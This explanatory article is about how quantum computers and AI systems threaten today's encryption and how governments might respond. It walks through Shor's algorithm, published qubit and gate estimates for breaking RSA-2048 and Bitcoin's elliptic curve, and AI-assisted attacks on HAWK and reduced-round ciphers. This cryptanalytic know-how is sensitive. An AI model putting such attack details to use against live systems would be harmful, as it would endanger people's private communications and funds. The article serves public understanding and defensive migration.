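# Governing quantum computing and other transformative technologies as AI grows more powerful

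## What quantum computers and advanced AI are, and why rules lag behind them

Quantum computers calculate with the quantum states of very small systems, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits. Engineers have built small, error-prone ones, and companies and governments have spent billions trying to build larger ones. A sufficiently large and reliable machine could break the encryption that protects most online payments and private messages. Artificial intelligence (AI) also affects encryption, because AI systems now do original mathematics, some of it about the codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Governments therefore face two fast-moving technologies that affect encryption, while biotechnology raises separate problems.

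All three may qualify as "transformative technologies", meaning technologies that could change an economy, a military balance or a society as much as electricity or nuclear weapons did. Because the definition depends on the size of the possible effect, a technology can meet it before anyone has built a full version. Whether quantum computing meets it depends on what the machines can do, which is narrower than popular accounts suggest.

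### Qubits, superposition and interference

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum counterpart, has two numbers, one for the outcome 0 and one for the outcome 1. These numbers, called amplitudes, can be negative or complex (involving the square root of minus one). Measuring a qubit with amplitudes a and b gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and the two probabilities add up to 1.

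Such a combination is called a superposition. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson explains that measuring an equal superposition of all possible answers gives one of them at random, which anyone could pick without a quantum computer. He therefore rejects many writers' description of a superposition as 0 and 1 at once, and their conclusion that a quantum computer tries every answer at the same time.

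The advantage comes from interference, which a single qubit can illustrate. Applying a standard operation called the Hadamard gate to a qubit in state 0 gives the outcomes 0 and 1 an amplitude of 1/√2 each. Measuring the qubit at this point would give either outcome with equal probability, like a coin toss. If the gate is instead applied a second time before measuring, the outcome 1 can arise in two ways, with contributions of +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. The two contributions to the outcome 0 are both +1/2 and add up to 1, so a measurement always gives 0. A second coin toss could not undo the first in this way, because probabilities are never negative and so cannot cancel.

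The designer of a quantum algorithm has to arrange the same kind of cancellation for every wrong answer, and reinforcement for the right one, without knowing the right one in advance. Researchers know how to do this only for problems with a special mathematical structure. A famous example is factoring large whole numbers, for which Peter Shor found a quantum method in 1994. According to Aaronson, almost all experts expect no quick quantum solution to the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through many cities.

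Even on suitable problems, a quantum computer's advantage is that its running time grows more slowly as the input gets larger. Suppose that an ordinary computer needs 2ⁿ steps for an input of n bits and a quantum computer needs n², but each quantum step takes a million times as long. The quantum computer is then slower for every input below 30 bits. At 100 bits, it takes as long as ten billion ordinary steps, while the ordinary computer needs more than 10³⁰.

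It is also very hard to prove that ordinary computers have no shortcut, and several supposed quantum speedups have disappeared when someone found one. On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced that a 70-qubit calculation lasting about 15 minutes had met the criteria for quantum advantage, meaning that ordinary computers could not practically match it. The first circuit of this kind had its qubits in a line, and other researchers soon used that layout to compute the exact probabilities of all its samples on ordinary machines, as *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) recounts.

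Policy documents do not always reflect these limits. United Nations University's *The Quantum Leap and the Digital Backbone* recommends quantum computers for work that needs "massive parallel processing power" and gives financial portfolios as an example. Aaronson rejects that explanation of quantum computers' speed, and most experts expect them to help only modestly, or not at all, with many important problems. Quantum computing counts as transformative mainly because it could break encryption that so much else depends on. A less certain reason is its potential for simulating chemistry.

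### Physical and logical qubits

Heat, stray electric fields and other contact with the surroundings can collapse qubits into ordinary bits before a calculation ends, an effect called decoherence. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, told Sandia Lab News (2026) that reliability matters more than speed in today's quantum computers. These machines can fail in dozens of ways, such as a laser drifting out of tune or one atom moving.

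The remedy is quantum error correction. Engineers combine many noisy hardware units, called physical qubits, into one reliable unit, called a logical qubit, and spread the information across the whole group. Reading the group directly would destroy the superposition, so extra qubits repeatedly check whether neighbouring members agree, which reveals errors but not the information itself. An ordinary computer, called the decoder, then uses the pattern of disagreements to work out which error probably occurred. Shor's first code used nine physical qubits for one logical qubit, and later codes used five, according to the review *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022). Current machines use larger groups because these can suppress errors further.

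Larger groups help only if the hardware is already good, since every added qubit is another source of errors. The introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) sets out the threshold theorem. Below a certain physical error rate, a bigger code lowers the logical error rate, in principle as far as engineers like. Above it, encoding makes matters worse. In the surface code, a common design on a square grid, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

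(p / p_thr)^((d+1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate, p_thr is the threshold and d, the code distance, measures the size of the grid. A surface code of distance d takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits.

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reported a distance-7 code operating below the threshold. It used 101 physical qubits, including four to remove one kind of fault, and the logical qubit had an error rate of 0.143% per correction cycle. Each increase of two in the distance cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.14. Many applications need error rates below one in ten billion. If the same factor held, reaching that rate would take a distance of about 51, or some 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit. Better hardware raises the factor, which greatly reduces the number of physical qubits needed.

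Better error-correcting codes also reduce the number of qubits needed. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) encoded two logical qubits in 20 physical ones, not counting the extra qubits that check for errors. They measured an error rate of about 0.005% per logical qubit per cycle, with a statistical range from 0.002% to 0.011%, on Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios machine.

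Headline counts of error-protected qubits should be read with care, however, because some codes only detect errors. In the IBM and Chicago experiment described in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), the code detected errors and the team discarded the flawed runs. This works for a short benchmark, but almost every run of a long calculation would contain an error, so factoring a large number requires a code that corrects errors as they occur.

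### How a browser reaches a bank

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key. Symmetric encryption is fast, and both sides use the same key. But a browser and a bank with no earlier contact must first agree on that key, while strangers may be reading everything they send. Public-key cryptography solves this problem with a pair of matching keys, one of which the owner publishes and the other of which the owner keeps secret. RSA and elliptic-curve schemes are the common kinds.

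*RFC 9846* (Rescorla) specifies the current version of TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that secures web connections. A typical connection starts with key agreement. One method is Diffie–Hellman, shown here with small numbers. Both sides know the numbers 23 and 5. The browser secretly picks 3, computes 5³ = 125, and sends the remainder after division by 23, which is 10. The bank secretly picks 7 and by the same steps sends 17. The browser then raises 17 to the power 3, and the bank raises 10 to the power 7. Both divide by 23 again and get the same remainder, 14, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper who has seen 23, 5, 10 and 17 still has to work out one of the secret powers, which is easy with numbers this small. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a large quantum computer could do it, but no ordinary computer could.

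Key agreement alone would give the browser a private connection without confirming that the other party is the bank. The bank therefore sends a certificate, in which a trusted organisation vouches that a particular public key belongs to the bank. The bank also signs the exchange so far with the matching private key, and the browser checks this digital signature with the public key. From then on, symmetric encryption protects the password, the balance and everything else, using keys that both sides derive from their shared number.

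A code-breaking quantum computer (officials call it a "cryptographically relevant quantum computer", or CRQC) would defeat both the key agreement and the signature, but the two threats begin at different times. An eavesdropper can record a connection today and read it once such a machine exists, which is called "harvest now, decrypt later". A forged signature is useful only at the moment of connection, when a fake bank site has to pass the browser's check, so forgery becomes a danger only once the machine exists. Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic, therefore tracks the two upgrades separately. In December 2026, GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reported Cloudflare's figure that 73% of human connections to its network used the new key agreement. Those connections still relied on the old kind of certificate.

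The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography (PQC), are public-key schemes that run on ordinary computers. Their designers expect them to resist attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers. *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, by the US standards agency NIST, explains that the first schemes the agency announced are based on hash functions, which reduce any data to a short fingerprint, and lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

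### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The leading AI systems are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and code. They have proved mathematical results that specialists had been unable to prove for decades. They often complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Cryptography relies on mathematical problems believed to be hard, so systems that can do new mathematics could directly weaken it. Around the start of December 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published new mathematics on the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography. The resulting attacks are far from practical because they would need quantum computers that do not exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still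 safe* (2026). Two days after publishing that assessment, Cloudflare (2026) still moved its own deadline for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legislatures can seldom act as fast as a company, which can move a deadline by two years in one announcement. Law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, which scholars of regulation call the pacing problem. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, blames gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulation and slow courts. As a result, he argues, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others escape meaningful oversight. He has since defended "soft law" for AI, meaning non-binding standards and codes, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*. He presents it as a poor instrument,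 but better than the alternatives. Soft law has the advantage of speed, but developers can ignore a code they dislike.

A second difficulty would remain even if lawmaking were faster. David Collingridge described it in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. To prevent a technology's harms, people must know what the harms will be while they can still change course, and they rarely do. In a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he writes that too little is known early on about the consequences to justify control, and that once they are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". According to the article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, control is harder at the later stage because people and institutions adjust to the technology, and those with an interest in its continuance obstruct change.

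Collingridge thought people could still control technology. His best-known remedy is to prefer technologies whose errors people can correct later, a quality he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling argue that writers on responsible innovation undervalue his other remedies, such as keeping several technical options open.

Quantum computing fits the dilemma badly because its main harm has been publicly known since 1994, decades before anyone could build the machine that would cause it. Even in December 2026, NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography* listed estimates of when a code-breaking machine might be built that ranged from 2030 to more than 30 years away. Some law already predates the technology, such as the US Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act of December 2022.

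Early knowledge of the problem did not make it easy to solve, because the vulnerable encryption became entrenched. Banks, browser makers and governments kept building on RSA and elliptic curves for years after Shor's result, and they now have to find and replace them in a very large number of systems. Some of the damage also comes before the machine exists, because attackers can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Crypto-agility, the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm in a system without rebuilding the system, is closely related to corrigibility.

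Collingridge's first difficulty remains for the other uses of quantum computers and for most uses of AI. The United Nations University article warns that governments which wait for quantum disruption "will govern in crisis". That seems right for encryption, where the harm and a remedy are both known. The article also says governments should define the permissible uses of quantum computing, but those rules would cover applications that nobody can yet describe with confidence. AI also makes encryption, the one part of the problem that looked settled, less certain, because it may bring code-breaking quantum computers sooner or expose flaws in the replacement encryption.

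Governments now face both technical questions and questions of authority. The technical ones are how close a code-breaking quantum computer is, what weaknesses AI systems have already found in current encryption and its replacements, how quickly the world can switch to those replacements, and how much AI and quantum computing speed each other up. The questions of authority include who should decide when a newly found weakness becomes public, whether states should restrict access to quantum computers and the most capable AI models, and whether states can speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones. If several such technologies arrive together, including biotechnology, there is also the question of which national and international institutions could keep the rules for each from working against the others.

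## How a quantum computer would break today's encryption, and how close one is

An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. In RSA-2048, a common size, N has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. The largest RSA challenge number that anyone has publicly factored has 896 bits. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had done it with idle graphics chips and the company's AI model Claude. RSA-2048 would take roughly 35 billion times as much work by the same method, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*

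A quantum computer would avoid that work by running the algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. The algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern, which the computer can find quickly using interference.

### Shor's algorithm

If N = 15, the base can be a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4.

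The period gives the factors. Since 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, 15 divides 7⁴ − 1, which equals (7² − 1)(7² + 1). The remainder of 7² is 4, so 15 also divides (4 − 1)(4 + 1), or 3 × 5. Neither 3 nor 5 is a multiple of 15, so each must share a factor with 15. Their greatest common divisors with 15 are 3 and 5. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, work through a more complicated case, N = 77 with base 18. The period is 30, 18¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 43, and the greatest common divisors of 77 with 42 and 44 are 7 and 11.

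Some bases fail. When the powers of 14 are divided by 15, the remainders alternate between 14 and 1, so the period is 2. The greatest common divisors of 15 with 13 and with 15 are then 1 and 15, which are not useful factors. An odd period also fails, because the method has to halve it. A random base works at least half the time, so a few attempts are usually enough.

An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, which for a 2,048-bit N can be hundreds of digits long. The quantum part of the algorithm does only that. For N = 15, with four qubits to hold the exponent, it works as follows:

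1. The computer puts the exponent qubits into an equal superposition of the numbers 0 to 15.
2. It computes the matching power of 7, keeping the remainder, in a separate set of qubits.
3. Suppose that measuring those separate qubits gives 4. The exponent qubits then hold only the exponents that lead to 4, which are 2, 6, 10 and 14. Their spacing is the period, but measuring them now would give just one of the four at random.
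4. The computer instead applies the quantum Fourier transform, which gives every possible outcome from 0 to 15 a contribution from each of the four exponents. For the outcome 1, the contributions are proportional to 1, i, −1 and −i, which add up to zero. For the outcome 4, all four are equal and reinforce each other. Only 0, 4, 8 and 12 survive, each with a probability of one quarter.
5. Dividing the measured outcome by 16 gives 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The denominator of 1/4 and 3/4 is the period. An outcome of 1/2 suggests a period of 2, which a quick check rules out, and 0 is no help, so in those cases the computer runs the circuit again.

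The cancellation is exact here because 16 is a multiple of 4. In general the surviving outcomes are slightly blurred, so the original algorithm uses about twice as many exponent qubits as N has bits, which lets an ordinary computer recover the exact fraction. The number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of bits in N, while the best known methods on ordinary computers need a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of that number.

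### Elliptic curves and symmetric ciphers

An elliptic-curve private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q you get by adding a fixed point G on the curve to itself d times. Working out d from Q is a "discrete logarithm" problem, like finding the secret power in the Diffie–Hellman exchange between the browser and the bank.

Shor's method here uses two exponents, a and b. The quantum computer calculates the point aG − bQ for a superposition of values of a and b. Because Q equals dG, where d is the private key, the result doesn't change when a increases by d and b increases by 1. The function therefore repeats along the direction (d, 1), which the Fourier transform reveals. Pappalardo and colleagues treat factoring and discrete logarithms as one mathematical problem, in which the quantum step has the same structure and only the ordinary computing before and after it differs.

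Elliptic-curve keys are short, typically 256 bits, because ordinary computers are even worse at attacking them than at factoring. Short keys are a disadvantage against a quantum computer, because breaking them takes a smaller calculation.

Nobody knows of a similar hidden period in AES, the standard symmetric cipher. The best general quantum attack on it is Grover's algorithm, from 1996, which searches through the possible keys. It starts by giving every key the same small amplitude. Each round flips the sign of the correct key's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which makes the correct one slightly larger. With K possible keys, a measurement after about √K rounds will probably give the correct key.

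For a 128-bit key, this means about 2⁶⁴ rounds instead of up to 2¹²⁸ guesses, but the rounds have to run one after another. Even at an optimistic 10 microseconds per round, the search would take millions of years. Sharing it among 100 machines would make it only ten times faster, and a 256-bit key would put it out of reach altogether. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues likewise see no credible threat from Grover's algorithm to the hash functions that hide many Bitcoin public keys, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026). The urgent problem is therefore public-key cryptography.

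### What it would take to break RSA-2048

Researchers estimate the resources an attack would need by designing the full circuit and counting mainly its logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit only if two others are both 1. These gates are hard to run on an error-corrected machine because each one uses up specially prepared "magic states", which take many physical qubits to make.

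In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million noisy physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of under a week. Both estimates assume a square grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours, one error per 1,000 gates, and an error-correction cycle of one microsecond. The reduction in qubits came from better arithmetic and denser error correction.

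The arithmetic builds on a 2024 result by Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher. Earlier circuits multiplied numbers as long as N, which took thousands of logical qubits. The 2024 method works with remainders after division by thousands of small primes. For example, 99 leaves 8 when divided by 13 and 14 when divided by 17, and no other number below 221 leaves both remainders. The circuit handles the primes one at a time, so it can reuse the same few qubits, and it keeps only the leading digits of the final result. The 2024 version needed little more than 1,000 logical qubits but about two trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney cut the gate count to 6.5 billion, using about 1,400 logical qubits and spreading the work over roughly nine runs of 12 hours each.

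Most of those logical qubits are idle at any moment. Gidney stores the idle ones in a "yoked" surface code, which adds checks across many blocks. Each idle logical qubit then takes 430 physical qubits, compared with 1,352 for an active one. He also uses a newer technique, called cultivation, to produce magic states in less space. The complete design has about 898,000 physical qubits, which he rounds up to a million.

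Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten on the same hardware, and the 2026 improvements for that kind of machine were in speed. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) lets several primes share one table lookup. Its circuit takes 2.66 days with just under a million physical qubits, compared with 3.10 days for Gidney's settings under the same timing model, and 16 hours with 3.2 million. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a search guided by a language model to bring the Toffoli gate count below a billion, but its circuit needs about 2,450 logical qubits, more than Gidney's.

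Estimates far below a million physical qubits assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) replaces the surface code with low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which pack more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones but need connections between distant qubits. The February version would break RSA-2048 in a month with under 100,000 qubits, or in a week with 139,000. In October, its developer, Iceberg Quantum, reduced the estimate to 72,000 qubits and 3.7 days, according to the news site PostQuantum. Babbush and colleagues object that the February design needed ten connections per qubit, which is harder to build than the four in a flat grid, and lacked an efficient decoder.

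Pappalardo and colleagues, most of them at the French company Alice & Bob, estimate that the attack would take 22,593 superconducting "cat qubits" and 3.14 days. An ordinary qubit is prone to bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the sign between them. Adding photons to a cat qubit makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. The error-correcting code can then correct mainly phase flips, which takes far fewer physical qubits. But the estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval were one hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

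| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Hardware assumed | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Square grid, surface code | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Same | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Same | 997,000 | 2.7 days |
| Sharma and Lau, faster version | Same | 3.2 million | 16 hours |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Long-range connections, LDPC codes | Under 100,000 | A month |
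| Pinnacle 1.2, October 2026, reported by PostQuantum | Same as Pinnacle | 72,000 | 3.7 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | Cat qubits, LDPC codes | 22,593 | 3.1 days |

A design that needs few qubits can also take a long time to run. In March 2026, Madelyn Cain and colleagues published a design that could run Shor's algorithm with as few as 10,000 neutral atoms. Sharma and Lau modelled RSA-2048 on two compact processors from that work and found that existing circuits would take about 25 years on one and 110 years on the other. A separate parallel design by Cain's team would take 97 days.

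### What it would take to break elliptic curves

Most estimates for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography use secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that protects Bitcoin. Daniel Litinski's circuit, which long had the lowest gate count, used around 200 million Toffoli gates, and his design needed about nine million physical qubits. Other researchers had reduced the number of logical qubits to 1,100, but only by using more than 100 billion gates.

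Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google Quantum AI, improved on both sides of this trade-off in 2026. One of their circuits uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million. They withheld the circuits but published a cryptographic proof that they have them. On the kind of hardware Gidney assumed, either circuit would run in about 20 minutes on fewer than half a million physical qubits.

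Other groups have since gone further. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a design with 1,457 logical qubits and 39 million gates. It also shows how to divide the attack into shorter runs, because an early machine might complete a short calculation without an error but fail at a long one. The best version uses 102 runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 12 million gates, and takes nearly nine times the total computing effort of the original design.

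Quantum computers will probably break elliptic-curve cryptography before RSA-2048. On comparable hardware, the attack takes about half as many physical qubits and minutes instead of days. One successful run is usually enough, as *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) notes, while the most efficient attacks on RSA need several. With cat qubits, Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that attacking the Bitcoin curve would take only about an hour but nearly 30,000 qubits, more than for RSA-2048. They describe the qubit count as an upper bound because they reused components designed for RSA.

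The type of hardware also determines what an attacker can do. Babbush and colleagues distinguish "fast-clock" machines, built from superconducting circuits, photons or silicon, from "slow-clock" machines, built from neutral atoms or trapped ions. Basic operations on slow-clock machines take 100 to 1,000 times as long. IonQ, which makes trapped-ion computers, estimates that 20,000 qubits could break a 256-bit curve in under 26 days. That is fast enough to read recorded messages or to forge signatures with a key that stays in use for years.

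A slow-clock quantum computer could not finish in time to steal a Bitcoin payment in transit. A payment reveals the sender's public key and then waits about ten minutes, on average, for the network to record it. A fast-clock machine could do half of its calculation in advance and finish about nine minutes after the key is revealed. Babbush and colleagues estimate that such a theft would succeed just under 41% of the time under idealised conditions.

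### The machines of late 2026

No existing machine comes close to these requirements. Gidney's design needs an error rate of about one in 10¹⁵ per logical qubit per correction cycle to give about 1,600 logical qubits a 93% chance of running for 12 hours without an error. Even the error rate of Quantinuum's Helios machine, about 0.005%, is 50 billion times too high.

Larger codes can close this gap only if the physical qubits also improve. If increasing the code size reduced errors only as much as it did in Google's 2024 surface-code experiment, reaching an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ would take a code distance of about 81 and, by Gidney's formula, some 13,400 physical qubits for each active logical qubit. Gidney assumes hardware good enough to reach that rate with a distance of 25 and a tenth as many qubits. Babbush and colleagues consider his assumed gate error rate consistent with a scaled-up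 version of Google's processors, but the 2024 device corrected errors much less effectively than his design requires.

News reports can make quantum computers look more advanced than they are. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) credits a result to 70 "error corrected" logical qubits. Its figures match an experiment by IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago, in which the code detected errors but did not correct them. The largest number that *Is RSA broken?* lists as factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware is 21.

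Different machines also have different strengths, so qubit counts are a poor basis for comparison. Sandia National Laboratories has developed a benchmark called QUOPS to compare them. According to Ivezic (2026), in *QUOPS Benchmark*, it covers hardware from Google, IBM and Quantinuum and measures how much of a machine's capacity goes to error correction.

Manufacturers plan to scale up their machines quickly. In its 2025 roadmap, IBM planned a machine for 2029 with 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million gates, followed in 2033 by one with 2,000 logical qubits that can run a billion. IonQ aimed that same year for two million physical qubits by 2030.

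IBM's 2029 machine would be too small to break encryption in current use. It would fall just short even of the milestone that Pappalardo and colleagues propose, a 512-bit Diffie–Hellman problem that needs 208 logical qubits and that ordinary computers can already solve. The 2033 machine would, on paper, be large enough to break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA-2048. One of Sharma and Lau's circuits for RSA-2048 needs 1,796 logical qubits and 171 million Toffoli gates per run. How comfortably it would fit on the 2033 machine depends on which gates IBM counts, and IBM's roadmap is only a plan.

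### Forecasts and reasons for doubt

Experts disagree widely about when a code-breaking machine will exist. In a 2024 survey by the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation, 32 specialists put the average chance of one within ten years at between 19% and 34%, depending on how one reads their answers. The same people would probably give higher odds now, because the survey came before Gidney's 2025 estimate and the developments that followed it. NIST lists an even wider range, from 2030 to more than 30 years away.

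In a draft that Gidney cites, NIST proposes to deprecate vulnerable encryption after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. These dates are deadlines for replacing the encryption, not forecasts of when a quantum computer will break it. Gidney supports them even though he does not expect a large enough machine by 2030, because, he writes, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

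The mathematics of the attack is not seriously disputed. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) formalises the attacks on RSA-2048 and on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, in a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. But its resource counts leave out noise, which is the source of most doubts about the attack.

Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's estimate assumes a grid without a single defective qubit. Real chips have defects, and working around them takes additional qubits. Designs with fewer qubits avoid some of this problem but add others. PostQuantum considers Pinnacle's need for long-range connections, real-time decoding and weeks of stable operation more important than its qubit count. The smallest estimates also tend to come from companies developing the hardware or design in question, such as Alice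 & Bob, Iceberg Quantum and IonQ.

Sceptics also point to the lack of progress in factoring. If 21 is still the record more than 30 years after Shor's paper, a 617-digit number seems very far off. Babbush and colleagues reply that factoring records are the wrong measure. They expect progress to come in jumps, as engineers solve particular problems such as connecting separate chips. Once engineers have solved them all in one design, they may break a 256-bit elliptic curve soon after a 32-bit one.

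Gidney's figures support that reply, because the resources needed for an attack grow slowly with the size of the key. Going from a 1,024-bit to a 2,048-bit RSA key increases the number of logical qubits needed from 742 to 1,399 and multiplies the number of gates by six. Even an 8,192-bit key would need only about 5,300 logical qubits. Anyone who built a machine that could factor a number of a few hundred bits with full error correction would therefore already have solved most of the engineering problems. For the same reason, longer RSA keys would not be a lasting defence.

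The size of the largest number a quantum computer has factored is therefore a poor warning sign. Better signs are how many logical qubits a machine can keep free of errors at once, for how many cycles, and how efficiently it can perform Toffoli gates on them. The machines of 2026 are many orders of magnitude short of what is needed on all of these measures, so a code-breaking computer is unlikely before 2030. One is plausible in the early 2030s if manufacturers come close to their roadmaps.

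However, outsiders may not be able to follow the last stages of development. Babbush and colleagues expect companies and governments to become more secretive as they approach a working machine, and they think thefts on a blockchain could reveal the first such machine before anyone announces it.

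## What AI systems have found in encryption

Attackers cannot use Shor's algorithm until someone builds a large enough quantum computer. But cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in cryptographic schemes, needs only mathematics and ordinary computers, and AI systems began producing notable cryptanalytic results in 2026.

AI systems have found mistakes in encryption software, including several that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in widely used cryptographic libraries. Developers can fix such mistakes with an update. A flaw in a scheme's mathematics is more serious because every correct implementation shares it, so the scheme itself has to change. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) later reported, on 28 July 2026, mathematical flaws in a proposed signature scheme and better attacks on weakened versions of several ciphers.

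### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate in NIST's competition for additional signature schemes, which opened in 2022, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its public key describes a very regular lattice in disguised form, and the private key removes the disguise. An attacker therefore has to solve a version of the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to work out how two descriptions of the same lattice correspond.

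Symmetry in a lattice can make an attack easier. A sheet of square graph paper looks the same after a quarter turn, and mathematicians call any such transformation of a lattice onto itself an automorphism. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of automorphism would allow an attack, but they did not know whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Claude found such an automorphism and used it to speed up enumeration, a systematic search for the secret.

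Several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours, with access to mathematical software and published research. The work cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices. Two of the copies looked into the decisive idea. One rejected it too early, but the other made it work. After exchanging messages, both concluded that the attack was sound. The researcher supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

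For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the estimated work fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic released code that demonstrates the attack. For the larger versions, The Hacker News (2026) gives estimates in logic gates, which fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. Both remain impractical to attack. The work required still grows exponentially with key size, so longer keys would restore the lost security, but they would have to be twice as long, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

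Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. They confirmed that it roughly halves the size of the hardest lattice problem an attacker has to solve, and they withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the attack became public. As the newsletter qtonicquantum points out, the designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics by then.

### Weakened versions of AES and other ciphers

AES encrypts data by repeating a scrambling step called a round. With a 128-bit key, it uses ten rounds. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin, and Claude improved an attack on the seven-round version.

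The attacker must have 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice (about 4 × 10³¹) encrypted under the secret key, which is too many for the attack to be practical. The attack saves time by storing intermediate results in a huge table and then looking for matches. At one stage, the earlier version had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Claude devised a "fingerprint" of the data that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further savings the whole attack runs 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures the running time.

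The model's first runs ended with messages that AES was too well studied to have anything easy left to find. A researcher replied with a few short prompts telling the model to look for new ideas and not to switch to another cipher. The model then reached the main idea of the attack in three days. Two Anthropic researchers, neither a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

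Anthropic also reported preliminary results on other ciphers, including LEA, an international standard for small, low-power devices, and Serpent, an older cipher with 32 rounds.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Attack found with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ steps | 2³⁸ steps |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ gates | 2¹⁰⁸ gates |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ gates | 2¹⁸² gates |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | 200 to 800 times faster |
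| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ message pairs, 2⁸⁶ work | Under 2³⁰ messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2⁷⁰ message pairs, 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical recovery of the full key |

None of these attacks affects a full cipher in use. Improvements on three other algorithms, Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1, were less than tenfold.

### Structured and unstructured lattices

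On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, written with unreleased versions of Claude. One describes a quantum attack on the kind of lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main US post-quantum standards for agreeing on keys and for digital signatures.

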